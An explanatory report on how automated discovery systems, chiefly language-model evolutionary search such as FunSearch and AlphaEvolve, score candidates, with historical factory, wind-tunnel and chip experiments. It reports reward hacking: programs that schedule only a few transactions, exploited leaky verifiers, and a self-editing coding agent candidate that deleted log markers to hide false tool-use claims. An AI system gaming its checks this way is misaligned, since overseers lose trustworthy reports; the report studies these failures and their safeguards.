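# From formal checks to real-world measurements: how automated discovery systems score their candidates

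## How evolutionary search with language models scores its candidates

Evolutionary search improves a program, design or recipe by trial and selection. Software produces many variants, scores each one, keeps the better ones and makes new variants from them. The method is decades old, but a large language model, a neural network trained on text and code, now writes the variants. Liang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoMaestro* that a language model reads a program before making a purposeful edit, whereas classical systems made random changes.

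Each variant is a candidate, and the fitness function, or scorer, is the procedure that gives it a number. Language models propose a lot of plausible nonsense, and the scorer keeps it from accumulating. In early language-model systems, the scorer was usually a short piece of code with a definite answer. Some newer systems take the number from a running chip, a laboratory instrument or customer behaviour. Such a number means something different from the result of a code check, and getting it can burden other people.

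### The loop

The user supplies a starting program, which may be trivial, and a scorer, and the loop then runs automatically. A database stores past candidates with their scores. The software picks one or more of them as parents, favouring high scorers, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. The language model returns an edited program. The scorer runs it, and the program and its score go into the database, where it can become a parent. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an early system that discards any program that crashes, exceeds its limits or gives invalid output. Many systems also split the database into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success does not displace all the other approaches.

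A pass-or-fail score gives the search little guidance on which failed candidates to improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore leave theorem proving outside their method's scope, because it is unclear how to grade an incomplete proof. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, met a milder form of the problem when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, because it gave credit for pairs that nearly touched.

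Measurements that take a lot of time and resources are practical as scorers only when a search needs few of them. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model and needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, say that around 100 compute-hours per candidate is feasible. They also describe scoring in stages, where a candidate must do well on small, quick tests before it reaches the more demanding ones.

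Evolutionary search is popular, but how much the feedback contributes is not fully settled. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution with asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best. Both methods use the scorer to choose the final program, but evolution also uses it to choose which earlier programs to build on. At equal spending on the model, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, and by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. Evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, so these margins are probably too low.

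### One generation, worked by hand

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must immediately go into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use few bins. The search evolves only the rule that chooses a bin for each item.

If bins have a capacity of 10 and items of sizes 4, 7, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 arrive in that order, any rule needs at least four bins because the sizes add up to 40. A rule's score can then be four divided by the number of bins it uses. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) uses a score of this form, dividing a lower bound on the number of bins by the number used and averaging the result over five fixed sets of 5,000 items.

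The database holds two old rules. First fit puts the item in the first bin with room, and best fit puts it in the bin that would have the least space left. The language model receives both rules and their scores and writes a new rule, "tight fit", which puts the item in a bin that it fills exactly. If there is no such bin, the rule uses one that would have at least 3 units left. Otherwise, it opens a new bin.

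| Candidate | Bins after the last item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First fit | 4+3, 7, 4+4, 6, 6, 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Best fit | 4+4, 7+3, 4+6, 6, 6 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Tight fit | 4+6, 7+3, 4+6, 4+6 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

Best fit goes wrong at the fourth item, a 4, which it puts in a bin with another 4. This leaves a gap of 2 that no item can fill. Tight fit instead puts the item in a new bin and later adds a 6 to it.

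Selection comes next. FunSearch turns scores into probabilities with the formula

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where s(i) is the score of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates j, and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the draw favours the leaders. (FunSearch applies it to clusters of programs with identical scores.) With T = 0.1 the three rules become parents with probabilities of about 3%, 12% and 85%. With T = 1 the figures are 28%, 32% and 39%, and the search goes on exploring weak ideas for longer.

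Tight fit is a simplified version of a rule that FunSearch found. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed one such program, evolved for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100. It puts an item in a bin if at most 7 units would remain; otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. It needs about 2% fewer bins than best fit with 500 items, but does worse on average with fewer than 90. The toy example shows the same pattern. After the fifth item, tight fit has four bins open and the other two rules have three. The score is exact only for the instances in the scorer, so a scorer that used only those five items would have ranked tight fit, the eventual winner, last.

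### Five kinds of scorer

What a score depends on varies a good deal from system to system, and so does what happens during a trial.

| Scorer | The number depends on | Same number on a repeat? | Does a trial affect anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed check | The candidate and fixed code or data | Yes | No |
| Simulator fed with recorded data | The candidate, the recording and the simulator's assumptions | Yes, with the same recording and random seed | No |
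| Timing on a real machine | The candidate, the hardware and whatever else is running | Only roughly | Not usually, unless others share the machine |
| Laboratory experiment | The candidate, materials, instruments and handling | Only roughly | Nobody outside the laboratory, as a rule; it uses up material and staff time |
| Live users | The candidate, and who turned up that week | No | Yes, everyone who receives the candidate |

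The packing score is a closed check. Verifying a mathematical construction and scoring on a fixed test set are also closed checks, provided that any random numbers come from a fixed seed. Georgiev and colleagues describe their fitness function as "a deterministic piece of code", and anyone with the code can recompute the result.

By that definition, a simulator with a frozen recording is also a closed check. It gets its own row because its score represents a quantity in a working system, such as the load on a data centre. Any error in how the simulator models that system passes into the score, and re-running the simulator doesn't remove it. Oved and colleagues found an example in a simulator that calculated the cost of plans for sending data across a network. It was supposed to take prices from the network but took them from the plan being tested. It therefore reported a fraction of the true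 cost for some plans, and the same fraction on every re-run.

Timings, laboratory results and user behaviour are measured scores, which can differ between repeated trials of the same candidate. Timings vary because other processes use the same machine, so a search that scored programs by elapsed time would give the same program different scores at different points in the run. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, Lin, Nian and Fang (2026) therefore counted tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) instead of measuring time.

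Laboratory experiments are slow, and they add variation from sources such as reagent purity and instrument calibration. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope. A laboratory can score candidates in an automatic loop only if machines, or people working to the loop's schedule, carry out each experiment and return a number.

The usual way to test a candidate on live users is an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which some users get the new version and the others keep the old one. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Microsoft's experimentation team, explains that holidays, competitors' moves and other product changes affect both groups alike, so any difference between the groups must come from the new version or from chance. The data are still worse than those from a closed check. *AgentX* (2026), on a system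 that tests changes to industrial recommenders, calls them "noisy, delayed, and sometimes partially missing". A bad candidate also gives some users a worse product during the test. It may change how they behave later, and so change the conditions under which the next candidate is tested. This is known as a performative effect.

### Selection score and final test

The same measurement can do two different jobs. A selection score works inside the loop and decides which candidates the search builds on. A final test comes after the search, on one or a few winners, and decides whether anyone adopts them. Consider two companies that evolve rules for ordering search results:

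- Company A scores 200 rules in a simulator, then gives the single best one to 1% of its users and adopts it if they click more.
- Company B gives each of the 200 rules to a small group of users, and their clicks decide which rules the language model rewrites next.

Companies A and B can both truthfully write "tested in production". Company A's users had no influence on which rules the search produced, and they encountered only one candidate, which had already passed testing in a simulator. In company B, users guided the whole search and were exposed to the candidates that failed.

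The same kind of scorer can both select candidates and test them afterwards. Lin and colleagues used closed checks for both when they evolved programs that rank documents. They used 60% of the queries in each of twelve datasets for the search and held out the other 40% for testing. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the average selection score rose from 0.251 for the starting program to 0.400. The average score on the held-out queries rose from 0.257 to 0.346, a gain about 60% as large. On one dataset, the selection score rose from 0.057 to 0.080 while the held-out score fell from 0.130 to 0.087.

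Measured scores make a separate final test even more necessary. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each is measured once with normally distributed noise. The highest reading will be on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the search will report an improvement where there is none. Measuring the winner again removes this bias because the new reading played no part in selecting it.

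### When the score and the goal come apart

What designers want is often too slow or too expensive to score, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure. Lin and colleagues used token counts as a proxy for running cost and delay. Dmitriev and colleagues describe how A/B tests use metrics that move within a short experiment as proxies for long-term satisfaction and business value.

One of their cases shows how a sensible proxy can mislead. The team behind the MSN home page moved a block of links higher up. The block's click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click, fell by 40%. But the page displayed the block three times as often, clicks on it rose by 74%, and revenue increased. An analyst can work this out quickly, but an automatic search that used click-through rate as its selection score would have dropped the change and built on another candidate.

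Reward hacking is raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 cases of this and related surprises, describes solutions that satisfy the letter of the task but do not solve it as desired. This can happen without intent, because selection favours any loophole that scores well. Oved and colleagues found a clear case in a task about scheduling database transactions. The best program reached five times the baseline's throughput by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. Selection then spread the trick, and in the worst run the 69 top-ranked programs were all versions of it. Once the researchers gave credit only to complete schedules, the search method's advantage over independent sampling shrank from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

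This scorer was written in code and gave repeatable results, so repeatability does not prevent exploitation. Georgiev and colleagues also saw their search exploit "leaky" verifiers, such as ones that checked a condition at a finite set of points when it had to hold everywhere. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes having a separate model session read the code of every candidate that passes and barring suspected hacks from becoming parents. This limits the spread of hacks to the extent that the reviewing model recognises them.

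When candidates are tested on live users, the common safeguard is the guardrail metric, a quantity that must stay within a set limit while another is being improved. Dmitriev and colleagues give page load time as an example. They accept a slight slowdown, since almost any new feature causes one, but generally not a large one. In *A/B Agent* (2026), results from live users guide successive strategies for an online marketplace. The first strategy would have counted as a success on sales alone, because it raised the value of goods sold by 1.1%, but the guardrail metrics worsened by 0.4% on average.

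Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* shows how adding guardrails makes a harmless change more likely to be rejected. The music-streaming company recommends a change only if at least one success metric improves and the data show that no guardrail has worsened beyond its margin, among other conditions. Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail. With five independent guardrails, it passes all of them about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), and with ten, about 11% of the time. The remedy is a larger test, which exposes more users to each candidate. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) derives a similar effect for its own blocking rule, which stops harmless changes more often when the experiment is noisier.

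A guardrail metric can also worsen for reasons unrelated to harm. When MSN began to open links in a new browser tab, the home page's average load time rose by 8.3%, although the page was no slower. People had stopped pressing the back button, so the average no longer included the quick reloads that had lowered it. The system in *AgentX* automatically blocks a candidate only when a guardrail worsens severely, and sends moderate cases to a person.

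## Fitness measured in factories, wind tunnels and chips before language models

In the 1950s and 1960s, before most fitness functions written as code existed, engineers ran search loops on working factories and in wind tunnels, scoring candidates by measurement. Systems that time programs on graphics chips or test recommender changes on live viewers partly return to this practice. The older experiments are worth knowing in detail because researchers often examined the winning design afterwards and found out why it had scored well.

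### Experiments on a working plant

George Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed that factory workers run experiments during normal production, because a shortage of technical specialists limited how fast industry could improve its processes. A plant should make "product plus information on how to improve the product", as quoted in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, Rutten's (2015) thesis on Box's method and its successors.

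The settings that work best in a laboratory are often only approximately right for a full-scale plant, where the equipment and surroundings differ. The best settings also shift as machines wear and raw materials change. Measurements on the plant itself reflect these differences and changes.

Experimenting on a production line is difficult because the company sells what the plant makes during the experiment. Laboratory experiments usually change the settings a lot to find out which ones matter, but Rutten notes that doing this on a production line would probably make some of the product unsaleable. In Box's method, workers vary two or three settings slightly around their best known values. They repeat the same few variations until a difference stands out from the noise, then move to the better settings and start again.

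Suppose a reactor normally runs at 120 °C for 60 minutes, and workers cycle through the four combinations of 119 or 121 °C and 59 or 61 minutes. The estimated effect of temperature is the average yield of the hotter batches minus that of the cooler ones. If the yields of single batches vary with standard deviation σ, the standard error after n cycles is σ/√n. If σ is 1 percentage point and the true effect is half a point, the standard error is twice the effect after one cycle and half the effect after 16 cycles, or 64 batches. Halving the temperature step would roughly halve the effect, and the workers would need four times as many batches to detect it. This is practical because they would be making the batches anyway.

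Rutten points out that a search using small steps can also get stuck at settings that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall, and recommends finding the right region by other means first. Small steps also do not guarantee acceptable product. According to *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015), earlier ways of adding limits to evolutionary operation ensure at most that the final settings respect those limits, so settings tried along the way may violate them.

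Industry adopted evolutionary operation. *Process Improvement Through Evolutionary Operation* (Sorensen, 1960), written at U.S. Steel's research laboratory, describes it as a way to supplement laboratory and pilot-plant work without disturbing production. Workers did the calculations by hand, which limited most applications to two or three settings. Rutten later automated the method and used it on a badminton-playing robot, cutting its energy use by 5% compared with the existing energy-saving controller.

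The score reflects the plant's current condition, so the winning settings are right for that plant at that time. Rutten therefore recommends the method both for finding an optimum and for following one that drifts, provided the drift is slower than the search.

### A plate in a wind tunnel

*Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), a history of the field, describes how Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel set out to improve wings and other slender bodies by experiment at the Technical University of Berlin. Their decisive test used a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. Each candidate was a way of folding the plate, and its score was its drag, with lower scores being better. The researchers already knew that a flat plate would have the least drag, so the experiment tested the search method.

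The standard methods of adjusting one joint at a time or following an estimated gradient failed, leaving the plate folded into an S. Rechenberg then suggested making small random changes and keeping only those that reduced the drag, and this worked. A random change can bend several joints together, so it can find improvements that adjusting any one joint would miss. Rechenberg reported the result in Berlin in 1964. The experimenters made the adjustments by hand at first, and Peter Bienert later built a robot to make them.

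This procedure uses real airflow instead of aerodynamic equations, so the search can draw on effects that the experimenter has never modelled. But the researchers could not tell from the drag readings near the S that a much better shape existed. They recognised the failure because they already knew the best shape, which people running a practical search rarely do.

Rechenberg (2000), in *Case studies in evolutionary experimentation and computation*, collects 14 applications, beginning with a wing-like construction in a wind tunnel. He argues that the method works only with "strong causality", which roughly means that similar designs have similar scores, at least within parts of the design space.

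### A circuit on a reconfigurable chip

In an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex, the search clearly used physics that designers normally leave out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how he evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. The circuit was meant to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by keeping its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other.

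Thompson allowed no clock or external timing components, which would have made the task trivial. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, whose 100 cells each respond within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the cells. A computer loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the output voltage added up over each burst. The score was proportional to

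|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|.

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was essential. With both set to 1, a circuit that connected the input directly to the output scored above zero because of small measurement quirks, and the search got stuck on it. Thompson calibrated the constants so that this useless circuit scored zero. The score also had to be graded, since earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed.

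The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates. At five seconds per trial, it took two to three weeks. The final circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then used a program to find which cells mattered. It fixed each cell in turn at a constant value and left it fixed if performance held up. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers follow rules that let them ignore these effects and treat the cells as logic gates. The score depended only on the output voltage, so it did not penalise circuits that broke those rules.

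The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that occurred during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady.

Thompson expected the circuit to depend on its particular chip as well, because nominally identical chips differ slightly. He did not try it on another chip, but moved it to a different region of the same one. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, while another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect. A further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

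As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A search can produce candidates that depend on anything that stays the same from trial to trial, so conditions that will vary in use should also vary in the trials.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a stranger result. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the score was

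a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The term a rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so the search would otherwise have had nothing to build on. Candidates with a frequency below 60 Hz scored only the a term, so the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply did not count as oscillation.

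Half of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the circuit board's metal tracks serving as the aerial. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but not against these signals, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

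Other circuits depended on different equipment in the room. Some needed the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to observe them, because it gave them a path to ground. Some stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Even in the successful oscillators, swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences to include. They see an advantage in physical experiments because these can discover new kinds of sensor. They name one predecessor, a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Electric current grew threads of iron in a dish of ferrous sulphate, and the user rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day, Pask trained such a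 device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although it started with no sound sensor.

To someone who wants an oscillator, however, the radio is a case of reward hacking. It is harder to anticipate than a loophole in code, because nobody has a complete list of what can influence a circuit in a laboratory, whereas a programmer can, in principle, find a simulator's flaws by reading its code.

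### Web pages tested on their visitors

In 2016, evolutionary search was already scoring web pages by how live visitors behaved. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017) describe Ascend, a product of their company, Sentient Technologies, in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*. A web designer lists the parts of a page that may change and the alternatives for each. Ascend combines these into candidate pages, sends visitors to each one and measures the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, register or do whatever else the site's owner wants. It then recombines the better pages and makes random changes to them.

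In one test, Ascend evolved the design of a form on a site that connects people with online courses. Varying nine elements gave 381,024 possible designs, and Ascend tried 111 of them over 60 days and four generations, in 599,008 user interactions. The best evolved design had a conversion rate of 8.22%, compared with 5.61% for the existing design.

A poor candidate loses conversions for the site's owner, so Miikkulainen and colleagues, like Box, started close to what already worked. Each of the 37 candidates in the first generation differed from the existing design in a single element. In *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2018) changed how Ascend divides visitors among candidates. A multi-armed bandit algorithm sends more visitors to the candidates where further visits are most useful. In one mode it aims to identify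 the best page reliably, and in another to keep the overall conversion rate high during the search.

The scores are noisy. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) gives a typical figure of about 2,000 users per candidate. At a conversion rate of 5.61%, the standard error is then about half a percentage point, so the order of similar pages is largely due to chance. Miikkulainen and colleagues accept this noise because weak evidence is enough to guide the search, and pages that survive a generation receive more visitors in the next.

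In a separate A/B test after the search, with about 6,500 interactions, the best design beat the old one by 43.5%, close to the 46.6% measured during the search. This is good evidence of a real gain, although the test was too small to distinguish a gain of 43% from one of 30%.

The winning designs had bright backgrounds and more active wording, such as "Get Started" instead of "Request Info" on the button. Anything that made visitors convert could raise a design's score, even if those visitors later dropped out of an unsuitable course. Miikkulainen and colleagues say that good designs gradually lose their advantage as seasons and trends change, and suggest repeating the search every few months or running it continuously on a small share of visitors.

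## Which scores the systems of 2024 to 2026 used

Ascend scored web pages on live visitors in 2016, but when language models began to write the candidates, most researchers went back to closed checks. The first language-model systems needed many scores, and closed checks run automatically and use few resources.

The table below lists ten prominent published examples from mathematics, robotics, software and data analysis, picked for variety. Its proportions do not reflect the field, because companies rarely publish their scorers and the table omits systems built around a single kind of measurement, such as laboratory robots. FunSearch and Eureka first appeared in late 2023, but FunSearch reached a journal and Eureka a conference in 2024.

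Some of these systems have not appeared earlier in this report. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues evolve reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's performance during training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes a coding agent that edits its own code. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve (Sakana AI, *ShinkaEvolve*) and CodeEvolve (Assumpção and colleagues, 2025) are open-source systems of the same type. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, by Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), presents Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). *Nature* published the work in May 2026, as Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*.

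| System | What it evolves | Selection score | Final test | Does the selection score depend on the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | A short function that builds a mathematical object or packs items | Size of the object, or bins used on fixed instances | Unseen instances, for packing | No |
| Evolution of Heuristics | Rules for packing, routing and scheduling | Average result on fixed instances | Other benchmark instances | No |
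| Eureka | Reward functions for simulated robots | Success at the task in a simulator, after training | New training runs in the same simulator | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs of up to hundreds of lines | Whatever the user's function returns | Varies by task | In some tasks, such as timed kernels |
| AlphaEvolve in Georgiev and colleagues | Search programs and general constructions | Best object found in a fixed time, or average over many cases | A proof, in a few cases | Barely, through the time limit |
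| OpenEvolve | Programs | Whatever the user's function returns | Up to the user | Up to the user |
| ShinkaEvolve | Circle packings; programs that direct a language model through mathematics problems | Total radius of the circles; share of problems solved | Problems from other years, for the mathematics programs | No, but sampled answers vary |
| CodeEvolve | Programs for some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | Quality of the construction | None needed beyond the check | No |
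| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | Share of fixed programming tasks solved | Other language models and programming languages | No, but sampled answers vary |
| ERA | Scientific software | Accuracy or quality on recorded data | Separate datasets, or later weeks | Only through the recordings |

ShinkaEvolve's mathematics programs and the Darwin Gödel Machine are borderline cases. Both are scored on fixed problems, but each candidate calls a language model whose answers vary between runs, so the same candidate can get different scores. The variation comes from the candidate itself, not the test conditions.

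The table also doesn't show how well each scorer is protected from the candidates. Eureka's candidates are reward functions, so a candidate could give itself a high score if the search used the reward that the candidate computes. Ma and colleagues instead score the trained robot with a separate, fixed measure of success. In an experiment without this separation, Zhang and colleagues wanted their agent to stop claiming to have used tools that it had not run. They detected false claims using special markers in the agent's logs, and one candidate got a perfect score by removing the markers.

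### How AlphaEvolve scores a candidate

A user of AlphaEvolve writes a function that scores each candidate with one or more numbers, which the search tries to maximize. For a mathematical problem, the function can be very short. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, and the function runs the candidate to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. In other tasks, the function trains and tests a neural network.

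AlphaEvolve's best-known early result was a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for the previous 56 years. Finding it needed a more careful scorer. The candidates were programs that search for ways to multiply two small matrices with few multiplications. The scorer ran each program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications found, along with the share of starting points that reached it. Because the share counted, programs that matched the record more reliably scored higher, even when they did not beat it. The scorer also rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers, so that solutions that were only approximately correct could not pass.

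Scoring in stages, called a cascade, can save most of the computing time. Suppose a quick test takes 1 hour, the full test takes 100, and one candidate in ten passes the quick test. Scoring 1,000 candidates then takes 1,000 + 100 × 100 = 11,000 hours instead of 100,000. This works only if the quick test predicts the result of the full one. A cascade that began with 50-item tests could have rejected FunSearch's packing rule, which works well only with many items.

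Users can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity. They can use the grade as an additional score or to reject candidates. It is less dependable than a coded check because a model may grade the same program differently the next time. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that their searches exploited.

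Novikov and colleagues found that adding metrics often improved the result on the main one, even when only that one mattered. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics are built differently, so showing them to the language model leads to more varied proposals.

AlphaEvolve allows about 100 compute-hours per candidate, some 300 times FunSearch's limit of 20 minutes on one processor, but its total compute use need not be larger. A million evaluations at FunSearch's limit would take about 330,000 processor-hours, the same number of hours AlphaEvolve would use on 3,300 candidates at 100 hours each. These totals assume every evaluation reaches its limit, and an accelerator does more computation in an hour than an ordinary processor. Still, slow scorers become practical when better language models waste fewer proposals. Sakana AI needed only 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's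 packing of 26 circles. If each test took an hour, 150 candidates would take one machine about six days.

Waiting time is a separate constraint. The matrix-multiplication program came from 15 changes, each building on earlier ones. If every test ran for 100 hours on one machine, 15 rounds would take two months. Splitting each test across 100 machines could reduce that to 15 hours. Most computations can be divided like this, but a four-day chemical reaction still takes four days in a laboratory with 100 reactors.

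AlphaEvolve relies on automated scoring, so it excludes manual experiments, which Novikov and colleagues describe as a limitation. It can still use some physical measurements. A computer can time a program without human help, and AlphaEvolve's first applications included kernels for Google's accelerators.

### Proofs and held-out data

The mathematics study by Georgiev, Tao and colleagues covers 67 problems. For most of them, a candidate is a program that searches for a good mathematical object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best object found so far. The program's score is the quality of the best object it finds.

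This makes the selection score depend slightly on the hardware, since a program on a faster machine can examine more objects in 100 seconds. The score also depends on when the program runs, because later programs start from better objects. Neither affects whether the result is valid, because anyone can check the final object on any computer.

A harder task is to find one recipe that works in infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces where coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime. The scorer built each candidate's set for many large primes and averaged the sizes, adjusted for the size of the space. A good average suggests that the recipe works for other primes, but testing a finite number of cases can't prove it. The researchers therefore gave promising recipes to Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google,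 and asked for a formula for the set's size and a proof. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for that, so the researchers checked them by hand.

ERA uses laboratory and hospital data collected before the search begins. Aygün and colleagues call its tasks "scorable" because a number measures how well a piece of scientific software performs them. A language model rewrites the software, and a tree search decides which version to develop next.

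One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories, removing differences caused by how each laboratory worked while keeping real biological ones. Aygün and colleagues ran the search on one dataset and tested the winning programs on six others, with about 1.7 million cells in total. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every method on the public leaderboard. The best one combined two existing methods and scored 14% higher than the best published method. The count of 40 does not depend on picking a winner, but the 14% may be slightly too high because the researchers identified the best program by its results on the six test datasets, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

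The second example looks more like a real-world test. Expert teams send weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions to a hub run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the hub combines them into one forecast. For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA selected a model using data from the preceding six weeks, then used it to predict the following weeks. ERA's average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast.

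However, Aygün and colleagues made their forecasts after the fact, with data available on 1 May 2025. The other teams had made theirs live, from incomplete and noisy early figures. If ERA's models learned from figures that hospitals had since corrected, they had an advantage that no live forecaster could have. Submitting forecasts before the admissions happen would remove this doubt, but it would mean waiting a season for the results.

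### Customers who write their own scorers

Nawalgaria announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and general release followed on 9 July 2026. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a customer supplies a starting program and a "deterministic" scorer. The customer's computer requests candidates from Google, runs the scorer on them and sends back the scores.

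This arrangement lets companies keep their data confidential, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the scorer. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that all the published gains come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. It is often unclear whether a company computed its gain on old data or measured it in operation.

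FM Logistic has published the most detail. In one of its Polish warehouses, with more than 17,700 picking locations, workers on electric trucks collect items for several orders in one tour. The search evolved the program that groups orders into tours. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes the scorer, which ran each candidate on 60 recorded tours, a little over an hour of work, and calculated the average distance travelled per item picked. Candidates lost points if they overloaded a truck, assigned a box twice, left orders out, delayed older orders or took too long to compute. Without the penalty for leaving orders out, a program could have shortened the tours by skipping distant items. Oved and colleagues found the same kind of loophole in transaction scheduling.

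The selection score therefore came from recorded data. FM Logistic then put the selected candidate into production and reports a 10.4% gain and a reduction in travel of more than 15,000 km a year. Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’* presents these as results of day-to-day operation, but also says the company tested each change in a simulation.

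The annual figure, at least, must be a projection. FM Logistic (2026) dates the introduction of AlphaEvolve to early 2026, and Klimowicz and Nawalgaria published the figure on 26 March, before the program could have run for a year. They also give it "at full operational scale", which suggests an extrapolation. A saving of 15,000 km at 10.4% implies a previous total of about 144,000 km a year, so the two figures may well be one result expressed in two ways. None of these accounts describes a comparison of distances in the warehouse before and after the change. The company could compare the old and new programs by alternating them from day to day, so that a change in the mix of orders would not be mistaken for a gain.

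Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to improve its forecast of demand over the next 28 days. The company reports that 200 rounds of search reduced its forecasting error by over 5%. The error measure is

WMAPE = Σ|sales − forecast| / Σ sales,

the total error as a share of total sales. The scorer combined the error over the first 7 days with the error over all 28, and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little. If the original error was 20%, a relative cut of 5% would bring it down to 19%, and a cut of 5 percentage points to 15%. Coolblue's statement, which Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, can be read either way.

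Coolblue also does not say which sales it used. The selection score almost certainly came from past sales, since 200 consecutive rounds of 28 days would take about 15 years. The 5% probably came from past sales too. Past sales are an imperfect record of demand because customers cannot buy what is out of stock. Coolblue says AlphaEvolve has proven able to improve its purchasing decisions, but gives no figure for stock levels or lost sales.

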